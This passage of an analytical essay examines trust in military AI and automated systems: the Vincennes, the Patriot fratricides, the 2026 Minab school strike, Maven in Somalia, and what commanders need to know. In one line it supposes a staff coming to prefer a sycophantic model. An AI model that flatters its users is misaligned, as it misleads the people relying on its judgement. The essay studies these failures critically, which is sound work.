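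Romeo and Conti's table places six studies under defence and lists no soldiers among their participants. In one, Tatasciore and Loft had 160 undergraduates manage simulated uncrewed vehicles and found that giving them feedback on their trust did not help. The West Point experiment involved future officers, but it compared them with the public and did not test a remedy.

This gap dates back to at least 2021, when Konaev, Huang and Chahal found in *Trusted Partners* that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly, and called for experiments under operational conditions. In 2026, Kahn and colleagues still described the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited. Until someone runs such experiments, exposure to failures looks like the most promising remedy for a force under time pressure, because it mostly takes time during training, while forced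 reflection takes time during the operation itself.

### Fit instead of general reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces pay too much attention to whether a tool is reliable in general. He argues that commanders should ask whether people, tools and procedures together suit a particular mission and can adapt as it changes. Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for classifiers, because someone can in principle check whether a vehicle was a launcher. Plans and forecasts of enemy intent are harder to judge, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

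He breaks fit into three parts, which a staff would reassess in every round of decisions: whether the system presents the relevant information accurately and in a form people can use, whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation, and whether feedback makes them revise those explanations in time. For instance, if an enemy brigade keeps moving in ways that the staff's assessment makes unlikely, the staff should reconsider the assessment even though no single movement disproves it.

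Aviation offers a clear case of fitting people to a tool. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps his hands off the control stick during the catapult launch because the computer sets the right angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely, even with an excellent pilot. He still watches the launch closely and remains responsible for the aircraft.

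The pooled experiments give Pfaff some support. The value of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task, and the 2026 update found better results when the two did different parts of the work. The finding about dividing the work is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour.

Pfaff argues his case without testing it, and fit is harder to measure than accuracy. He remarks that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but that standard is too loose for choosing targets near a school. A staff that judges fit by how comfortable the software is to work with could also come to prefer a sycophantic model. Reliability still matters, because good procedures can't make up for a detector that guesses.

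For tasks with known answers, a unit can partly measure for itself how well its analysts' trust in a piece of software matches the software's reliability. It could take 400 old images, run the software on all of them, and have analysts judge half without the software and half with it. Suppose the analysts score 72 per cent alone, the software 88, and the two together 80. The software is helping the analysts, but they are overruling too many of its right answers. The unit could then accept the software's labels in clear weather, have analysts judge the images taken in dust or fog, and run the test again.

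## Three accidents involving automated military systems

Most experiments on trust in automated advice tested students or online workers, who had little at stake. Accidents provide evidence about real crews and real weapons, but nobody can rerun one with a single thing changed, so experts who agree on what happened can still disagree about why. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner. In 2003 Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2026 an American missile hit a primary school. The software in the first two cases did not learn from examples, so those cases are evidence about how people supervise automation, not about machine learning.

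### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian territorial waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew classify them and matches weapons to targets. The crew was already fighting Iranian vessels when an aircraft from Iran appeared on the radar. The crew had reason to expect an air attack because intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

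Radar operators mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending as it approached, as an attacker might, but it was climbing. The captain had to decide whether to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared, and the ship fired two missiles. They destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

The official investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data, including the altitude. Investigators and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They described "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit it. In a CSET study, Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that even people trained to be sceptical of a system can fail to use the information it provides.

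The political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges this reading in *Machine Failing*, which traces several military accidents to the way contractors developed the software. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read one figure, wait, read another and subtract, either mentally or on a scratch pad. If the screen shows 9,000 feet and, 20 seconds later, 10,000, an operator who is following several contacts during a gun battle may notice only the second number and miss that the aircraft is climbing.

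Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with forerunners of the system during the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he had argued for an indicator showing the change in altitude, and he recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it. Ding attributes the indicator's omission to the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests in sequence, so users give most of their feedback when it is too late to change much. Jaffe remembers sending the Navy a requirements document and getting a single meeting of a few hours in response.

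Jaffe had lost the argument at RCA, and the accident may have affected his memory of it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, collected evidence that doesn't have this weakness. It published a critical report on Aegis testing three weeks after the accident, but its staff had done the interviews beforehand, between September 1987 and March 1988. The auditors listed many limitations in the tests, including two in those held at sea. Simulated threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to start from events such as an aircraft leaving the test area. A crew could do well in those tests without facing an ambiguous aircraft in the middle of another fight.

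There are also two more specific explanations of why people said "descending". One is that somebody misread the aircraft's shrinking distance as its altitude. The other comes from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. The system may have automatically changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another American ship was using for it, and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

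The explanations differ on whether the crew rejected correct output at all, and on what would have caught the mistake.

| What may have happened | Did the crew reject correct output? | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| They saw that it was climbing and did not believe it | Yes | Asking what evidence showed an attack |
| They misread the altitude, or read the distance instead | No | Reading out the altitude twice, some seconds apart |
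| The system had reused the track number | No | Comparing the track's position with the aircraft's |

The *Vincennes* accident is a case of under-trust only if the crew decided to overrule correct data from Aegis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin presented it that way in their work on West Point cadets. That reading is more plausible if Aegis had labelled the aircraft as civilian, as Kahn and colleagues state in the CSET study. Ding says only that the system's data was accurate, and he cites later research that found information overload and awkward displays to be more likely explanations than a shared bias. On that evidence, the crew probably misread the data instead of deciding to overrule it, which makes the accident a weak example of algorithm aversion.

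Ding's explanation is incomplete too. Other Aegis crews used similar displays without shooting down an airliner, so the display may have made the mistake more likely but can't explain it alone. The crew also mattered. A *Newsweek* investigation found that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a fellow officer, used his screen for sticky notes. Ding points out that the 153-page Fogarty report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This suggests the investigators didn't examine the design closely, though it doesn't show what they would have found if they had.

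Within the four minutes, the captain could have asked for the altitude, waited ten seconds and asked again. A higher second reading would have contradicted the report that the aircraft was descending. But if the track number had changed, both readings would have been for the aircraft landing on the carrier, and someone would have had to notice that track 4474 was in the wrong place. Before the ship sailed, its officers could have learned that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and drilled the crew to report two successive altitudes.

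### Patriot, March and April 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

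By Ding's count, these three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Compared with the 41,000 aircraft sorties of the first month, they come to about one in 14,000. The per-sortie rate makes Patriot's record look good, but a crew about to fire needs the per-engagement rate, which indicates how likely a target is to be friendly at that point.

Aircraft carry identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio query. This equipment worked badly with Patriot, as it had in training exercises before the war. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

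A different fault contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. When several Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. The extra radars helped cause the error, although crews would normally expect them to make the picture more reliable.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades at the Army Research Laboratory, puts much of the blame on training. In at least some of the incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved firing on an aircraft that the software had misidentified. Hawley argued that a semi-automatic system run by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Kahn and colleagues also cite criticism that the Army's air defence training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Operators had learned to react fast and trust the system.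 On this view, the crews showed automation bias by acting on the system's wrong advice.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, because they would have had just as little time and information to overrule the software. If the screen shows a missile, the aircraft doesn't answer the query and a minute remains, even an excellent crew has little evidence to judge by unless it can reach someone who knows which friendly aircraft are nearby. Ding traces the problem to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise Patriot's software. As with Aegis, users had little influence until the design was nearly complete. Hawley says of one early Patriot interface that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

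Hawley is also one of Ding's main sources. After the accidents, Hawley's laboratory began studying operators' alertness, then widened the study to cover 20 years of Patriot's development. It ended by warning against blaming the operators too much. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares spread responsibility among designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. Their explanation fits the evidence better than one based on training or acquisition alone, because the design left operators to handle the system's rarest and hardest failures and training did not prepare them to do so.

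A third explanation is normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. It explains the false missile tracks fairly well, since designers would have struggled to foresee how several radars would interact. But it is a poor explanation for the identification failures, because operators and pilots knew about them beforehand.

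An earlier Patriot failure supports Ding's argument more strongly. In February 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it. Even a skilled operator couldn't have detected the error from the console, but an officer who had been told about it could have ordered regular restarts.

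Ding has less evidence that closer contact with users makes software safer. His positive example is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built through repeated rounds of user feedback. The software began to fail as the number of flights rose, and engineers working with its users made several repairs within 12 hours. This was a single 17-day operation, and a scheduling mistake would probably have caused an aircraft to be diverted rather than shot down.

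Kahn and colleagues look instead at how each service runs its system. Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, ranging from the most manual, in which a person identifies each aircraft, to the most automatic, in which the system fires at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops it.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement as the default, under guidance from 2002 | Human decisions, even when automatic modes are available |
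| Identifying an aircraft | Greater reliance on the system | Several qualified sailors share the task |
| Training | Quick reactions and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may malfunction |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a preference for the machine and the Navy a preference for people, and that both approaches carry risks. Their comparison supports the point that two organisations can use similar technology very differently, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, since the *Vincennes* killed far more people than the Patriot batteries did. The Navy training manual they quote also dates from 1991, three years after that accident. According to the same passage, if an aircraft gives no correct reply and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule by hand could have fired on the Tornado too.

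The Army chose its default because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide, but in this war nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

The operators could have discovered little of this in a minute, but their commanders had much longer and could have learned about the identification problems from exercises. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. After a few days of fighting, it was also clear how many friendly aircraft were in the air. A commander could have told crews to check with a higher headquarters before firing at a lone track, accepting that the delay might let a real missile through. About ten days passed between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18. The technical faults were different, so fixing the first might not have prevented the second accident, but a general rule requiring outside confirmation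 might have.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who had accurate data but only four minutes to use it, the planners in the third case probably had years, but much of their data was wrong. In the opening hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

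The school had once been part of a military compound, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the rest. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. These findings come from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Analysts later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

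The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Minab entry was not an isolated error, since some target records for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

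*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, gave the first detailed explanation of the strike. It drew on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could review. People would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite pictures for changes. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether anyone had asked for one.

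Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Public sources, including Iranian business listings, showed the school. His argument holds for software that searches those sources or compares old pictures with new ones, but software that takes its targets from the faulty database would repeat the error faster. His sources were describing normal practice before the inquiry had reported, so they could not always say what had actually happened.

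In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's findings about the role of commanders. Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If the officials are right, the problem was known at the time, at least in general terms. A warning that many records are old is less useful than a warning about one school, but it is a good reason to check the records before using them.

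In September, Bloomberg reported that officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished review blamed old data and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely, given US policy, but it doesn't settle whether the person judged the target independently or simply accepted the recommendation.

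The March and September reports could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, Maven could have ranked it with hundreds of others, and officers could have assumed from its place on the list that somebody had checked it. "Over-reliance on AI" could also mean that an automated check found nothing, or that headquarters cut back human checks to keep up with the software, and each of these possibilities would call for a different remedy.

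The UN mission also published its findings in September. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), it concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the neighbouring military site had gone astray. That conclusion is compatible with a database error, because a missile can hit its intended target even if the planners were wrong about what the building was. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a different accusation from knowingly attacking schoolchildren. The panel is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than that for a criminal conviction. The Associated Press therefore wrote of possible war crimes in a story that Gulf News carried as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.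 The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so their account lacks the American side.

The Pentagon's inquiry could fill many of these gaps, but it remains unpublished. A general from outside Central Command led it, and Central Command received the findings in April. The Jerusalem Post reports that publication was delayed further because officials wanted to look more closely at targeting mistakes that went back years. As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a few officers, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

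The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven suggested the school on its own or copied it from an existing list, what the last reviewers saw, or how long they spent reviewing it. The public also doesn't know whether anyone used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

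Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Automated checks could help a great deal if they draw on recent images and public maps, but much less if they compare the target list with other records copied from the same database. Reviewers might also look less closely at a target once they know software has checked it, as Skitka's students did with their gauges. No published figures show how many errors the new checks have found or missed.

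The best-supported explanation for the failure at Minab is stale data, made worse by systems that did not share information. Automation bias is a plausible second cause, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials describing a document that is not public. Ding wrote about older accidents, but his emphasis on decisions made long before an operation fits Minab, where the fatal gap between two databases had existed for years. Staffing was probably a factor too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

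A staff officer could not have known about the analyst's note without access to the tool that held it, but he could have asked for the date of the newest image of each target. A seven-year-old image of a site in a city would have been a reason to look again. He could also have had someone search public maps and websites. At ten minutes each, searching for all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken about 167 hours, or less than two and a half days for the six reviewers in the earlier example, each working twelve hours a day. That is a lot of work during a battle, but it is little compared with the decades spent compiling the list.

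### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to find out by studying American strikes in Somalia, where it had recorded reported strikes since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of Shabibi's article, compares the two years before and after December 2017, when Katrina Manson found that Maven had reached an airbase there. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of his findings, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row divides the deaths by the number of strikes.

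| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with numbers this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

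The comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes made around the same time. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the number of deaths per strike, or both, even without AI.

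Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, but points out that a system designed to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. If Maven caused some of the extra strikes, comparing deaths per strike would leave out part of its effect. The figures are inconsistent with a large fall in harm after Maven arrived, but they don't rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer and that the looser rules outweighed the improvement.

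Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third lost his right arm, and he said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. The commander could have known about this limit, but he may not have known how to find out more in the time he had.

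The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outside researchers can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. The Pentagon could make that comparison itself if its records are complete, using strikes from the same months and under the same rules. It would still have to account for differences between the targets, since crews may have used Maven mainly when a target was hard to find.

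## What a commander has to know and whether knowing is enough

In each of these accidents, somebody knew about a relevant fault beforehand. An engineer had argued for the missing altitude indicator, Patriot's identification problems had shown up in exercises, and an analyst had recorded changes at the school. The knowledge either didn't reach an officer who could act on it or didn't move him to act. That is the natural argument for teaching commanders how AI fails, and it depends on four premises:

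1. Commanders answer for operations that use AI.
2. A system's reliability changes with conditions, and the software may not announce the change.
3. An officer who knows those conditions can change how people use the system in time to matter.
4. Education can give officers this knowledge, and they can still use it under stress.

If all four premises are true, educating commanders will prevent some harm. The premises don't show that education will prevent more harm than the same effort spent on better software, and critics of training mostly dispute this stronger claim. The premises also depend on each other. If officers can't act on what they know, their responsibility is no reason to teach them, though it may be a reason to give them better tools or hold someone else responsible.

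### Who answers for the result

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions likewise requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, so a commander responsible for one is more likely to face an inquiry than a trial.

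The main American rule on understanding these systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires the services to review their training and doctrine periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The services must also certify that operators are trained, but the directive doesn't require this for commanders. Combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, which they can hardly do without knowing what the testing covered.

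The directive does not always require a human in the loop, although the official also told NOTUS that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, usually after senior officials have approved the weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that some fielded weapons could run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. With these weapons, the commander's orders help keep a person in the decision to attack.

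It is unclear how much of this applies to software that ranks targets. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to operators and prioritise the ones they select. A program that only produces a list for people to pass to separate aircraft may or may not count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Even if the directive doesn't cover a program, the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles do, and they call for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the department's AI.

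The directive is also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so an officer needs to check which version is in force. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. Congress has separately required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days and give the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

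International commitments are weaker. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for training against automation bias, is not legally binding. It says states should train both the people who approve the use of military AI and those who operate it well enough to judge its use in context. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible because accountability can't pass to a machine. But as of March 2026 they still had not agreed on a definition of such weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the talks concern weapons that choose their own targets more than target lists that a person approves.

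The rule that commanders answer for the result is therefore well established. It is less certain that anyone enforces it, since the Pentagon has still not published its inquiry into Minab.

### Reliability that changes without notice

The second premise has the strongest evidence of the four. Maven's early algorithms lost much of their accuracy outside the desert, and the confidence of the Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program stayed high when most of its answers were wrong.

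Agents built on language models add a further difficulty because they can succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at ones people find easy. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) went through METR's raw results for Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task but twice failed a ten-second task that a model from three years earlier had completed. A commander who sees a lieutenant do something difficult can reasonably trust him with something simple, but that inference fails with an agent, so Nichols wants commanders to qualify agents task by task. His own experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby, but the METR results don't depend on it.

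Some critics think this unevenness means that educating officers can't work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, contrasts modern AI with the fixed rules of Aegis and Patriot, whose engineers could trace why a given input produced a given output. Nobody can do that reliably with a large trained model, so a week's instruction won't enable a colonel to explain mistakes that the model's own developers can't.

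But a colonel seldom needs an explanation of how the system reached its output. He needs to know how often it is wrong in forest, at night, with this camera, and a staff can measure that without examining the inside of the model. The Patriot's traceable rules helped engineers afterwards, but they were little help to crews who had about a minute to decide. Opacity is a problem in conditions where nobody has measured the error rate, because without an explanation nobody can predict how the system will behave there. An officer can have only a modest understanding of an opaque system, but he can still learn to recognise these conditions and treat the output as a lead to investigate.

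### Acting in time

A more serious objection to the third premise is that the pace of modern targeting turns human approval into a formality. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. Feldstein later told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence was "exceedingly small". Nobody has published the actual review times, so this is informed opinion.

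Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, goes further in Military Times. He calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure", because attention fades and skills decay until that person can no longer supervise anything. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The operator's confirmation was the safeguard, but the machine often halted with poorly explained error messages, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Faulty software caused overdoses in six patients, three of whom died. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and delivered an overdose each time.

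More careful operators might not have saved those patients, because the screen didn't distinguish a trivial halt from a dangerous one. The people running the clinics were better placed, because they could have seen that staff were confirming hundreds of halts a day and that confirmations had become meaningless. A commander can look for the same sign by asking how many recommendations reviewers reject and how many planted errors they catch. Both figures matter because a low rejection rate alone could just mean that the system is accurate.

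The commander can also change the pace, which operators can't. Suppose one target in 20 on a list is wrong, and the six reviewers in the earlier example catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones in 20 minutes but only 40 per cent in ten. These rates are invented, but reviewers are likely to miss more errors when they rush.

| Targets reviewed per day | Minutes for each | Wrong targets on the list | Wrong targets approved |
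|---|---|---|---|
| 432 | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| 216 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

Halving the pace cuts wrong approvals by more than four-fifths, because reviewers see fewer bad targets and catch a larger share of them. It also leaves 216 targets waiting, and if some are launchers that fire tomorrow, the delay will also lead to deaths. A better order would separate targets by urgency, since a launcher may move within the hour. A building will still be there next week, so there is rarely a reason to hurry its review, even when surprise is a reason to strike many buildings at once.

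This reply has limits, because a junior commander may have a quota from above. All he can do then is report how many targets his staff can review properly and ask which ones to drop. In missile defence the enemy sets the pace, so an officer has to use his knowledge beforehand, by choosing the mode, the zones in which the system may fire and the outside check before it does. The time to act on such knowledge is usually before the crisis. In the accidents, the crews had only minutes, but there were ten days between the two fatal Patriot shootdowns and years in which to correct the Minab record.

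Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is long enough for an operator who already has doubts to stop a weapon, but too short for anyone to find out how old a target record is.

### Knowledge under stress

The premise about education is the weakest. In the experiments, students practised with a failing aid and were tested on the same day, and the benefit didn't extend to other kinds of failure. General knowledge of AI has no clear protective effect. No published experiment appears to show that commanders who studied AI failures make better decisions months later, during an operation and on little sleep.

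Officers can get around part of this problem by turning what they know into orders while they still have time to think. A commander who understands distribution shift can write a rule to suspend the software if four of the day's 20 checked detections are wrong. The sergeant on duty at three in the morning can then apply the rule by counting errors, without having to remember the theory. The commander needs to remember it only until he writes the rule, though under pressure he'll also need the discipline not to override it. This argument is based on how orders work, not on test results.

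### Whether better testing would do more

Even if educating commanders works, the money and attention might do more good if spent on how systems are designed and bought. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It wants suppliers to pass a certification before they win a contract and to provide a standard document listing the system's training data, known failure modes and suitable uses.

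American practice has been moving the other way. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January strategy that requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of such models on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. NSPM-11 makes assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it neither names an office to provide it nor directs any funding. Kane and Chaudhry favour rapid adoption but object to this approach, partly because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

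Whether training users or redesigning the software would let fewer errors through depends on the size of each effect. In an invented example, a system makes 100 errors a month and its users catch 40, so 60 get through. If training raises the share they catch to 60 per cent, 40 get through. If a redesign halves the errors and users still catch 40 per cent of them, 30 get through. With both, 20 get through. The redesign prevents more errors in this example, but training would prevent more if the improvement in the software were much smaller. Nobody has measured either effect for a military system, and users may check less once the software improves.

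The objection is right about faults that no user can see. Even a well-trained operator could not have seen the Therac-25's software errors or Patriot's timing drift. The objection is less persuasive when the software works as tested but the situation differs from the tests. No laboratory can test a detector on a coast that nobody has photographed, and a supplier's list of suitable uses protects people only if an officer compares it with the use he has in mind. The 30-day rule makes officers who do this more necessary for now, since units will receive models before anyone has tested them on the units' own tasks.

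### What each person needs to know

Each person needs to know whatever would change a decision he has the authority to make. A commander sets the purpose, place and pace, so he needs to know which conditions alter the error rates, but not how training adjusts the numbers inside a model. An operator can't change the pace but sees the original image, so he needs to be able to recognise a bad label.

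| | Must understand | Must ask | Must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Which conditions change the error rates, and what each kind of error would cost here | Where did anyone test this, and for what use? How many outputs can the staff check properly? | Limit the place, purpose and pace; write a rule for stopping; keep to it |
| Staff officer | Which component or record produced each claim, and how the wording of a question sways a language model | When did someone last confirm this? Which independent source supports it? | Trace a claim to its source, run a local trial, keep a log of errors |
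| Operator | How misses, false alarms and wrong labels appear on this screen, and in which conditions his own eye is better | Does the image support the label? What lies outside the box? | Judge an image without the label, reject the label, report the error, switch the software off |

Some entries have stronger evidence than others. Field reports and tests support the point about conditions, though most of the military figures are old or incomplete. What happened at Minab supports asking when someone last confirmed a record. Experiments with civilians support asking language models neutral questions and practicing with real failures. It follows from arithmetic that an analyst needs to know his own accuracy to tell when to overrule the machine.

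The division of labour between the roles is a matter of judgement, and so is the claim that commanders need this knowledge themselves and can't just rely on a well-informed staff. The best reason for that claim is that only the commander can accept a slower pace, and he is unlikely to do so for a reason he doesn't understand. CSET's proposals for operator examinations, regular unit certification and a responsible AI officer in each unit are also judgements. They borrow from military safety programmes, and no one has published a comparison of units with and without these measures.

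### A ranked target list in a new theatre

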